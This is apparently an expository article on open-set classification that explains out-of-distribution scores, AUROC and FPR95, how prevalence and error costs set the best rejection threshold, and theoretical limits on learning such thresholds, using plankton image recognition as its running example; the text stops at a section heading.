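# From out-of-distribution scores to accept-or-reject decisions in open-set classification

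## Open-set classification and the scores it relies on

Open-set classification, usually called open-set recognition in the research literature, is the task of assigning an input to one of a fixed list of classes or rejecting it if it belongs to none of them. Ordinary classifiers always assign a class. They rely on the closed-set assumption that every input will come from a class in the training data. This assumption often fails outside the laboratory. For example, face-recognition systems receive images of strangers, and diagnostic systems receive cases of diseases that were missing from their training data.

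Plankton monitoring has the same problem. Imaging instruments photograph these small drifting organisms in numbers that nobody could sort by hand, so software labels the pictures. Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, give two reasons why the software keeps meeting things it has no label for: the instruments also photograph particles that are not plankton, and the species in the water differ from region to region. They released a collection of zooplankton images from the Baltic Sea, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, built an open-set test from it. They trained a classifier on ten of the twenty categories, among them water fleas, copepods, snails and bristle worms, and held back the other ten: eight kinds of organism, bivalves for instance, plus bubbles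 and fibres. (Most of the ten training categories are genera or larger groups rather than single species.)

### Why a closed-set classifier must mislabel

A classifier of this kind turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $f(x)$, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture looks like. A final layer turns the features into ten logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_{10}(x)$, one raw score per class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

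$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The classifier assigns each image to the class with the largest probability. The ten probabilities add up to one for any image, and every class is a type of plankton, so the classifier assigns even a bubble to a plankton class.

The winning probability is often high even for a bubble. The classifier that Chen and colleagues trained was good by the usual standard, naming 96.6% of known images correctly. Yet its winning probability averaged 0.71 on images from the held-back categories and exceeded 0.90 on 28.0% of them. The results were worse for bubbles and fibres than for the unlisted organisms, with an average of 0.86 and 57% of images above 0.90.

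Classifiers can be overconfident on unknown inputs partly because training divides the whole feature space among the known classes, including regions where no training image lies. With a linear final layer, moving away from a boundary between classes widens the gap between the logits and pushes the winning probability towards one. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, describe the same effect in support vector machines, an older type of classifier, where an unknown input far from the boundary gets a wrong label on very strong evidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random pixels to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average winning probability of 91%.

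### Known classes, unknown classes and the decision rule

A known class is one that the classifier learned to name in training. An unknown class is absent from training, but its members can appear when the classifier is in use. "Unknown" is relative to the training classes, so bivalves are an unknown class here even though marine biologists can identify them.

*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) uses more specific terms. Its "known known classes" are the known classes above, and its "unknown unknown classes" are those about which training provides no information. "Known unknown classes" consist of labelled examples of background or other unwanted material. A plankton laboratory could collect examples of bubbles and add them as an eleventh class. This would deal with bubbles, but would not settle how the classifier treats other kinds of objects missing from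 its training data. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* concludes that a background class is not enough to handle unknown inputs.

An open-set classifier needs a way to say "none of these". The usual way is to compute a second number for each input, an out-of-distribution (OOD) score $s(x)$, which is higher the more unusual the input looks to the model, and to compare it with a threshold $t$:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the class with the largest } z_k(x), & \text{if } s(x) \le t \\ \text{reject as unknown}, & \text{if } s(x) > t \end{cases}$$

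Many papers instead use a score that is high for familiar inputs, and accept an input when its score is at least the threshold. Multiplying the score and the threshold by $-1$ converts between the two conventions.

The rule is old and simple, and people still use it. Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) write it in exactly this form in *Open Horizons*. *Face-trace* (2026), which traces a synthetic face image to the generator that made it, rejects an image as the work of an unlisted generator when the image's score exceeds a threshold. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) applies a threshold to the similarity between a vein scan and the closest enrolled person.

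### Four scores

All four scores below come from an already trained classifier and require no retraining. The simplest takes the classifier's confidence and turns it round:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

Under maximum softmax probability (MSP), an image counts as unusual when no class has a high probability. The score is one minus the highest class probability, so with ten classes it ranges from almost 0 to 0.9.

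Softmax discards some information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose one image has a top logit of 12 and nine others of 4, and a second image has a top logit of 6 and nine others of $-2$. The gap is 8 in both cases, so both images get a winning probability of 0.997 and the same MSP score, though the network responded to the second much more weakly. The negative maximum logit keeps that difference:

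$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_k z_k(x)$$

A low maximum logit (the largest class score before softmax) suggests that an image is unusual. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found that a detector based on this score beat earlier methods on large problems with hundreds of classes. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) adopted the score for open-set work on the grounds that unknown images tend to produce feature vectors of smaller magnitude, a difference that softmax largely normalises away.

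Energy, the score that Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, pools all the logits:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a constant called the temperature, commonly set to 1. An image looks unusual when its logits are low across the classes. Energy is a smoothed version of the negative maximum logit. By an inequality in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the two differ by at most $T \log K$ for $K$ classes, which is 2.3 for the plankton classifier at $T = 1$.

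Liu and colleagues also show that, at $T = 1$, the logarithm of the winning softmax probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit. Known inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so the two signals partly cancel in the sum. Their example uses a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number got winning probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of $-11.19$ and $-7.11$, respectively.

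They go further and argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the data, which would give the score a theoretical justification that softmax confidence lacks. This claim seems too strong for an ordinary classifier, because adding the same number to all ten logits of an image changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities or the standard training loss. Training can favour low energy for known images, but it does not determine its absolute level. The main reason to use energy is that it has worked well in experiments.

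The fourth score ignores the logits and measures distance in feature space. Let $\mu_c$ be the average feature vector of the training images in class $c$:

$$s_{\text{dist}}(x) = \min_c \lVert f(x) - \mu_c \rVert$$

An image looks unusual when it lies far from the typical member of every known class. Plain distance treats all directions alike, although features may vary widely within a class in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis version corrects for this with $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the features around their class means, which all the classes share:

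$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \min_c \, (f(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced a distance score for neural networks that gives more weight to departures in directions where known images barely vary. They found that it separated known from unknown images better than plain distance did.

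No score performs best on every dataset. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, compared methods across nine image datasets and found that the maximum logit and energy tended to do best. On the three plankton datasets of Chen and colleagues, however, plain MSP ranked images best. The scale also varies with both the score and the model, so a threshold $t$ is meaningful only for a particular combination of the two. When Bhatti and colleagues set thresholds to reject 95% of unknown images, the Mahalanobis threshold was 937 with one image encoder and 466 with another, and the energy thresholds were $-11.6$ and $-6.7$.

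Unknown classes that closely resemble a known one are hard for all such rules to reject. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) reports that methods that threshold a single score widely accept these inputs with high confidence, and that a stronger image encoder can make the problem worse.

### Two kinds of error

Any threshold produces some mixture of two errors.

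| | The rule accepts and names a known class | The rule rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Input from a known class | Correct, if the name is right | False rejection |
| Input from an unknown class | False acceptance | Correct |

A *Daphnia* (a water flea) that ends up in the reject pile is a false rejection. A bubble that enters the records as a copepod is a false acceptance. As rates, with each computed within its own row of the table:

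$$\text{FR}(t) = P(s(x) > t \mid \text{known}), \qquad \text{FA}(t) = P(s(x) \le t \mid \text{unknown})$$

Raising $t$ makes the rule more lenient, so false rejections fall or stay the same, while false acceptances rise or stay the same. Reducing both at once requires a better score.

The upper left cell also includes errors that *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) calls misidentification, in which the rule accepts a known input but gives it the wrong known name. If the classifier would have called a *Daphnia* a copepod but the rule rejects the image, the table counts a false rejection, even though the rejection kept a wrong name out of the records.

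### ROC curves, AUROC and FPR95

Researchers mostly compare scores without choosing a threshold $t$. For every value of $t$, they plot the share of unknown inputs that the rule rejects against the share of known inputs that it rejects, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A good score gives a curve that climbs steeply at the left, where the rule rejects most unknown inputs but few known ones.

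The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random unknown input scores higher than a random known one, counting ties as half. Suppose three known images score 0.01, 0.05 and 0.40, and two unknown images score 0.20 and 0.60. The unknown image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one unknown and one known image, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1. Bhatti and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.88 with one encoder and 0.48, slightly below chance, with another.

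FPR95 measures a single point on the curve, the share of unknown inputs that the rule accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. This is FA at the threshold where FR is 5%. FPR95 and AUROC can rank two scores differently. Liu and colleagues found that, with house-number photographs as the unknowns, replacing the MSP score with energy improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but worsened AUROC from 0.919 to 0.910.

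FPR95 stands for the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but papers differ on which class is "positive". Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues treat known inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Chen and colleagues, in the plankton study, and Bhatti and colleagues treat unknown inputs as positive, so their "FPR@95" is the share of *known* inputs that the rule rejects when it rejects 95% of unknown ones. Bhatti and colleagues report 87.4% for MSP with one encoder, which means that the rule kept only 759 of 6,000 known images. A reader used to the other convention would think that the rule accepted 87.4% of unknown images.

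Even papers from the same year can differ in which class they treat as positive. *Face-trace* fixes its "false positive rate" at 5% on images from known generators, so this is a false rejection rate. The vein-recognition paper uses the same term for a rate measured on unknowns, which is a false acceptance rate. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it stays the same when the positive class is swapped and the sign of the score is reversed.

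The energy formula printed in *Open Horizons* lacks its minus sign, so anyone who copied it would rank the most familiar images as the most unusual. The negative energy thresholds in the paper's results suggest that the experiments used the correct version.

### Origins

Classifiers that can decline to answer are much older than neural networks of this kind. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting inputs and the relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. In his closed setting, every input belonged to a known class, and the classifier rejected inputs to avoid guessing between classes that looked alike. Geng and colleagues warn against confusing this reject option with open-set recognition, since an unknown input may not look ambiguous, as the confident mislabelling of bubbles shows.

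Face recognition research had already dealt with unknown people when Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the first formal statement of the general problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They insisted that a classifier must be able to reject an input as well as return the most likely class, which made the accept-or-reject decision part of the problem from the start. Their formulation penalised a classifier for assigning known classes to regions far from its training data, and it allowed for hard limits on errors, such as a maximum false acceptance rate.

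The softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel (preprint 2016, conference paper 2017) shifted the emphasis to the score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to evaluate detectors. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose AUROC as one of their two measures because it "sidesteps the issue of threshold selection". This was reasonable because they were comparing scores across many tasks in vision, language and speech, and no single threshold would have made sense for all of them. The practice spread, and in 2024 Wang and colleagues described AUROC as standard in both OOD detection and open-set recognition.

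## Why a ranking does not settle the decision

Hendrycks and Gimpel could leave out the threshold because they were comparing scores. Anyone who uses an open-set classifier has to choose one, and a high AUROC is little help in deciding where to set it. The scale of a score is arbitrary. The best threshold depends on how often unknown inputs occur and how serious each kind of error is, and the false acceptance rate depends on inputs that nobody has collected yet.

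### Score values carry no fixed meaning

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing transformation, such as doubling every score, leaves it unchanged. But the transformation can change decisions at a fixed threshold.

Suppose four known images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four unknown images score 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Of the sixteen pairs of one known and one unknown image, only one is in the wrong order (the known image at 0.6 and the unknown one at 0.4), so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Now cube every score and keep the threshold at 0.5:

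| | Known images | Unknown images | AUROC | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 15/16 | 1 | 1 |
| Cubed scores | 0.001, 0.008, 0.027, 0.216 | 0.064, 0.343, 0.512, 0.729 | 15/16 | 0 | 2 |

Moving the threshold to $0.5^3 = 0.125$ restores the original decisions. The ranking therefore determines which combinations of errors are possible, but not which threshold produces each one. This matters whenever the model changes. For instance, halving all of a classifier's logits leaves its predicted classes and maximum-logit ranking unchanged, but the threshold must also be halved to keep the same accept-or-reject decisions.

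Decisions can be fragile even when the ranking is perfect. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking the written reasoning of language models, points out that scores can be perfectly ordered while a large share of them lie close to the threshold. If every known input scored 0.49 and every unknown one 0.51, the AUROC would be 1 and a threshold of 0.50 would make no errors, yet a change of 0.02 in any input's score could reverse the decision on it.

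### Prevalence and costs move the best threshold

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, the share of inputs in use that come from unknown classes. Let $c_R$ be the cost of a false rejection and $c_A$ the cost of a false acceptance. Leaving aside the cost of giving a known input the wrong known name, the average cost per input at threshold $t$ is

$$C(t) = (1-\pi)\, c_R\, \text{FR}(t) + \pi\, c_A\, \text{FA}(t)$$

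To see how the best threshold moves, suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for known inputs and 2 for unknown inputs. The difference between a random unknown score and a random known one then has mean 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, about 0.92, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At threshold $t$, the false-rejection rate is $\text{FR}(t) = 1 - \Phi(t)$ and the false-acceptance rate is $\text{FA}(t) = \Phi(t-2)$.

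Raising $t$ a little removes false rejections at a rate of $\varphi(t)$ and adds false acceptances at a rate of $\varphi(t-2)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. At the best threshold, the weighted gain and loss balance:

$$\pi\, c_A\, \varphi(t-2) = (1-\pi)\, c_R\, \varphi(t)$$

The ratio $\varphi(t-2)/\varphi(t)$ simplifies to $e^{2t-2}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$t^* = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{(1-\pi)\, c_R}{\pi\, c_A}$$

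The AUROC is 0.92 in every row of the following table, but the best decision rules are very different.

| Prevalence | Cost of a false acceptance, relative to a false rejection | Best threshold | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.00 (0.995) | 16.0% | 15.7% |

The threshold that minimises the number of errors can still accept 90% of unknown inputs. Among 10,000 inputs at a prevalence of 1%, 100 are unknown. A threshold of 1.00 rejects 1,571 known inputs and accepts 16 unknown ones, which makes 1,587 errors. A threshold of 3.30 makes 95 errors, of which 90 are false acceptances. Accepting everything would make 100 errors, so if both kinds of error count equally, a score with an AUROC of 0.92 prevents at most five errors here.

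Low prevalence is common in neighbouring fields. According to *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020), the prior probability of an anomaly should be only slightly above zero in most real-world settings. Treating the two errors as equally bad is harder to defend, since people usually install a rejection rule because they think a false acceptance is worse. If it is 100 times as bad, that offsets the low prevalence and the best threshold returns to about 1.00.

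The formula also shows when a conventional threshold is optimal. In this model, accepting 95% of known inputs means setting $t$ at about 1.64, which also accepts 36% of unknown ones. This threshold is optimal when $(1-\pi)c_R$ is 3.6 times $\pi c_A$. If half of all inputs are unknown, a false rejection must therefore be judged 3.6 times as bad as a false acceptance, whereas if only 1% are unknown, a false acceptance must be judged 27 times as bad as a false rejection.

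Nothing in the argument requires normal distributions. If $p_K$ and $p_U$ are the densities of known and unknown scores, the rule with the lowest average cost rejects an input when

$$\frac{p_U(s)}{p_K(s)} > \frac{(1-\pi)\, c_R}{\pi\, c_A}$$

When the ratio on the left rises with the score, this rule is equivalent to a single threshold on the score. The ratio at that threshold equals the slope of the ROC curve there, so prevalence and costs determine one point on the curve, while AUROC summarizes the whole curve.

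Prevalence can even change which of two scores is more useful. Suppose a second score puts half of the unknown inputs at 10, far above the known ones, and gives the other half the same $N(0,1)$ distribution as the known inputs. Its AUROC is only 0.75. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a threshold of 5 works best, because it rejects the unknowns at 10 and almost nothing else. At a prevalence of 50%, this rule gets 25% of inputs wrong, against 15.9% for the original score. At a prevalence of 1%, it makes 50 errors in 10,000 inputs, against 95 for the original, so the second score is better despite its much lower AUROC.

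Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tuned thresholds for monitors, which are detectors that reject a classifier's wrong predictions. They first chose each threshold to maximise F1, a measure that combines the share of rejections that are right with the share of wrong predictions caught. In 116 of 864 experiments, the chosen threshold rejected every input in the evaluation set. They attributed this to the imbalance between correct and wrong predictions in the tuning data.

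### Known data do not reveal the false acceptance rate

Users can state their costs and sometimes estimate prevalence, but the formula also needs $p_U$, the distribution of scores for unknown inputs. Benchmark researchers and users differ most in what they know about $p_U$. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a benchmark task in which researchers do not know the density of either the known or the unknown group but have samples of both, whereas someone about to deploy a classifier has samples of known inputs only.

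These samples are enough to estimate the false rejection rate at any threshold, but not the false acceptance rate. In the normal model, a threshold of 1.64 rejects 5% of known inputs whatever the unknowns are like. With the same known data, it accepts 74% of the unknowns if their scores average 1, 36% if they average 2, and 9% if they average 3.

Real detectors show gaps of this size. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares a fitted detector's apparent performance with the same detector's performance on held-out unknowns, using thresholds that accept 95% of known inputs. With ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one detector appeared to miss 5.0% of unknown images but missed 35.3% of held-out ones. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, the figures were 26.2% and 79.8%.

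Unlabelled data from actual use would help, but not enough. Suppose 10% of the images from a plankton instrument score far above the rest. Perhaps 10% of the images come from unknown classes and all of them stand out. Or perhaps 20% do, and half of those score just like known images. If $K$ is the distribution of known scores and $V$ that of the high-scoring group, the instrument's output is the same either way:

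$$0.9K + 0.1V = 0.8K + 0.2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}K + \tfrac{1}{2}V\right)$$

A threshold between the two groups has a false acceptance rate of zero in one case and about 50% in the other. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) similarly proves that, for methods that set a threshold from older known examples and a window of recent unlabelled data, two situations can produce identical observations but require different thresholds. Any such method therefore needs a further assumption to choose between them. The paper links this difficulty to work on novelty detection by Blanchard and colleagues (2010).

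### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out when more known examples solve the problem. They consider a collection of possible situations, each with a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of unknown inputs and a prevalence. An algorithm takes $n$ labelled known examples and returns a rule. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected loss approaches that of the best available rule as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection.

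Their central result concerns one pair of distributions at every possible prevalence. Write $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ for the average loss of a rule $h$ on known inputs and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ for its average loss on unknown ones. Detection is learnable in this setting if and only if, for every $\pi$,

$$\inf_h \left[(1-\pi) R^{\text{in}}(h) + \pi R^{\text{out}}(h)\right] = (1-\pi) \inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \pi \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

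where $\inf$ means the lowest value that the available rules can approach. In words, a single rule must be able to do about as well on known inputs as the best rule for known inputs, and about as well on unknown inputs as the best rule for those.

The normal model fails this test. If only the choice between accepting and rejecting counts, a rule that accepts everything has no loss on known inputs and a rule that rejects everything has none on unknown inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is 15.9% at a prevalence of 50%, because the two distributions overlap. The underlying problem is that the best threshold depends on the prevalence, as the table of thresholds shows, but known examples look the same at every prevalence. An algorithm trained only on known examples therefore has no basis for returning 1.00 when the prevalence is 50% and 3.30 when it is 1%. If it always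 returns 1.00, it gets 15.9% of inputs wrong at every prevalence, although an error rate of 0.95% is achievable when the prevalence is 1%, and a larger sample of known examples does not close this gap.

Fang and colleagues illustrate this with an energy-based detector trained on 15,000 to 25,000 examples. Where known and unknown inputs overlapped, the detector's loss was linear in prevalence, but the lowest achievable loss was not.

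Therefore, no nontrivial family of rules makes detection learnable across all conceivable situations. Even without overlap, detection is still not learnable in general. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of rules with finite VC dimension, where VC dimension measures how complicated a pattern a family can fit. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable, and typical neural networks have one.

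The positive results need stronger assumptions. If there are finitely many candidate distributions of known inputs, detection is learnable exactly when each has a rule that comes close to the best both on known inputs and on every unknown distribution that might accompany it. For neural networks with softmax or energy scores, when known and unknown inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee seems to have little practical use. A more useful result covers cases where a minimum distance separates all unknown inputs from all known ones, as might be true of photographs and handwritten digits. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

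Some of these difficulties affect the ranking as well as the threshold. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper, shows that ignorance of the unknowns remains a problem when AUROC is the goal, even though prevalence no longer matters. Suppose the known inputs follow $N(0,1)$ and the unknown inputs could follow either $N(2,1)$ or $N(-2,1)$. Ranking inputs by $x$ gives an AUROC of 0.92 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. Ranking them by their distance from zero gives 0.86 in both, which is safer but not the best available in either case. The known data are not enough to determine which ranking to use.

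Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, replied that the theory had become too pessimistic to explain why detectors often work. They distinguished uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every situation in the collection, from non-uniform learnability, where the sample size needed may vary with the situation.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that even when known and unknown inputs never overlap, detection may not be learnable in the weaker, non-uniform sense. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension suffices when a perfect rule exists. The counterexample uses rules that accept every point of an interval except one. If all unknown inputs are at the excluded point, a finite sample of known inputs may not reveal where it is. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no algorithm can guarantee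 an expected error rate below $\pi(1-\pi)$ in every case without overlap. When 10% of inputs are unknown, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate from accepting everything.

The paper then shows that the accept-or-reject decision can be learned under one extra assumption. Every unknown input must lie more than a distance $\tau$ from every known one, with $\tau$ given in advance. An algorithm can then accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, and as the sample grows it accepts nearly all known ones. Uniform learnability follows if the known inputs also fit inside a region of limited size. Similar results hold without this gap if one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density.

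This algorithm applies a threshold $\tau$ to a distance score, and the value of $\tau$ comes from an assumption about the unknowns rather than from the known data. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because benchmark data happen to have such helpful properties. That seems plausible, but it would mean that success on a benchmark carries over only to applications whose data share those properties.

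*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) treats the accept-or-reject part of open-set classification as learning a category from members alone. It traces the theory to Natarajan, who remarked in 1987 that an adversary who can choose any distribution can make such a learner wrong almost all the time.

These theorems show that no general procedure can use known data alone to set a threshold with a guaranteed false acceptance rate. Because they are worst-case results, they do not imply that a particular detector will fail on bubbles.

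### Why a perfect density model is not enough

The scores in the previous section mostly come from classifiers, which learn to tell known classes apart and need not learn what makes an input unlike all of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, consider this mismatch fundamental. A density model seems better suited because it estimates how probable each input is under the distribution of known inputs, and the user rejects inputs with low density.

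Researchers found that density models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own animals and vehicles, so rejecting low-density inputs worked worse than chance. The models may have been inaccurate, but it is harder to say whether an accurate model would be enough.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that, apart from degenerate cases, every score built on the true density of known inputs does no better than guessing on some distribution of unknowns. In their example, the known inputs form a round, normally distributed cloud in the plane, so density depends only on distance from the centre. The unknowns are produced by moving each point onto a single diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre. The line and the cloud are easy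 to tell apart on a plot, but their points have exactly the same distribution of densities under the known distribution, so a density score has an AUROC of 0.5.

*GradPCA* (2025) contains a similar theorem for detectors in general and changes the task in response. Its detector should reject any input outside the support of the known distribution (the region where known inputs can occur), regardless of which distribution the input came from. This gives a clear target, but the detector is no longer expected to reject unknowns that fall inside the support.

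When known and unknown inputs overlap, a wrong density model can separate them better than the right one. Zhang and colleagues took an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 and treated its density as the true density. They drew 40,000 images from it, trained a second model on them for only 50 rounds, and tested both models on photographs of celebrities' faces. The true density reached an AUROC of 0.96, and the second model reached 0.98. The second model gave lower densities to all images, but the drop was larger for faces. The ideal score is a ratio of two densities, as in the threshold rule above, and an error in $p_K$ can accidentally bring the density score closer to that ratio.

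Zhang and colleagues nevertheless blame inaccurate models for the house-number failures. They think it reasonable to assume that sampling from the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number. If so, a perfect model would give every house number a density of zero, and the ranking would be flawless. They also show that a small inaccuracy is enough to cause failures. Suppose a million known images are equally likely and there are 10,000 possible unknown images. A model that wrongly spreads 1% of the total probability evenly over the unknown images makes each of them more likely than any known image, but its average log-probability on known images falls by only 0.01, from $-13.82$ to $-13.83$.

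Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that the problem would remain with a perfect model, because density depends on how one chooses to describe the input. If an invertible function $f$ re-encodes $x$ as $z = f(x)$, the density changes with the amount of local stretching. In one dimension,

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose the body lengths of a known species have a density of 0.2 per millimetre at 1 mm and 0.4 per millimetre at 3 mm, so a 1 mm animal looks more unusual than a 3 mm one. If we instead measure the animals by length cubed, a rough measure of volume, the new scale stretches small differences in length by a factor of 3 at 1 mm and 27 at 3 mm. The densities are divided by those factors and become 0.067 and 0.015. The longer animal now looks more unusual, although the animals and the information about them are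 the same. Cubing an input can therefore reverse a density ranking, even though cubing the scores themselves would not change their order.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that re-encoding the data can give its points almost any densities. A re-encoding can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. In one of their illustrations, a few white pixels stand out in a nearly black image. The white pixels have the same density as the far more numerous black ones, because the black ones are spread over many slightly different shades. A density rule treats a rare dark grey as the only anomaly.

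Zhang and colleagues pointed out that an input outside the support stays outside under any invertible re-encoding, so its density cannot rise above that of a known input. Le Lan and Dinh replied that adding any amount of normally distributed noise, however small, to either set of images makes the supports overlap, and that practical density models spread some probability over every possible input. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the assumption of separate supports untestable. They seem right that current models are inaccurate, and Le Lan and Dinh seem right about thresholds. With separate supports and a perfect model, a user could reject every input of density zero, but a fitted model that gives no input a density of zero offers no such natural threshold.

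Re-encoding does not change density ratios, because the stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels. But Le Lan and Dinh note that a ratio needs an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. That distribution is $p_U$, which the known data do not provide.

### The case for threshold-free metrics

AUROC is still useful for comparing scores because it does not depend on their scales, which can differ as much as those in the experiments of Bhatti and colleagues. The developer of a new score usually cannot know whether it will be used in a plankton survey or a face scanner at a door. Any threshold would make a comparison meant for many users depend on one user's prevalence and weighting of errors. Fang and colleagues say researchers turned to AUROC and similar measures because the prevalence is unknown.

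*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, uses AUROC alongside several other measures. Its reporting template separates threshold-free discrimination from thresholded decisions. This separation seems sensible, and it is compatible with other metrics that take the threshold into account.

A high AUROC also guarantees that a reasonable threshold exists for the unknowns in the test. Suppose the false rejection and false acceptance rates added up to more than some number $e$ at every threshold. The ROC curve would then stay below a diagonal line that cuts a triangle of area $e^2/2$ off the top left corner of the plot, and the AUROC could not exceed $1 - e^2/2$. Turning this round, some threshold must satisfy

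$$\text{FR}(t) + \text{FA}(t) \le \sqrt{2(1 - \text{AUROC})}$$

For an AUROC of 0.92, the bound is 0.40, and the sum under the normal model is somewhat lower, at 0.32 when $t = 1$. For an AUROC of 0.99, the bound is 0.14.

Dang and colleagues note that high values suggest a good threshold exists but do not ensure that it is easy to find. Even a threshold with a small sum of error rates may not be good enough. In the normal model at a prevalence of 1%, the threshold with the smallest sum rejects 1,571 known inputs to catch 84 unknown ones, which would be acceptable in some applications but not in others.

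AUROC also depends on the mix of inputs within the known and unknown groups, although prevalence does not affect it. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) stresses that AUROC also compares inputs from different subgroups, so a high AUROC within every subgroup does not ensure a high AUROC overall. Suppose a score gives known and unknown images 0.1 and 0.3 with one camera, and 0.6 and 0.8 with another. It separates them perfectly for each camera, but known images from the second camera score higher than unknown images from the first. If both cameras have the same prevalence and the first supplies a share $q$ of the images, the overall AUROC is $1 - q(1-q)$. This is 0.75 when the cameras supply equal shares and 0.91 when one of them supplies 90% of the images, so a rival score with an AUROC of 0.80 for any mix of the two cameras would rank higher in the first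 case and lower in the second.

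## Stating what the classifier should reject

Under the cost formula in the previous section, a classifier should reject members of unknown classes and accept everything else. Before setting a threshold, a builder has to decide whether this is the right target. Three images from a plankton instrument illustrate the choice. The first shows a bivalve, which belongs to none of the ten training classes. The second shows a copepod in water far cloudier than in any training image. The third shows a *Daphnia* at an angle that causes the classifier to label it a copepod.

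| Image | Unknown class? | Unfamiliar conditions? | Would the classifier mislabel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bivalve | Yes | No | Always |
| Copepod in cloudy water | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| *Daphnia* at a misleading angle | No | No | Yes |

Each column of the table represents a possible target for rejection. Researchers in OOD detection have worked on all of these targets, often with the same scores. They call the arrival of a new class a semantic shift and a change in conditions a covariate shift.

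### Known objects in snow and fog

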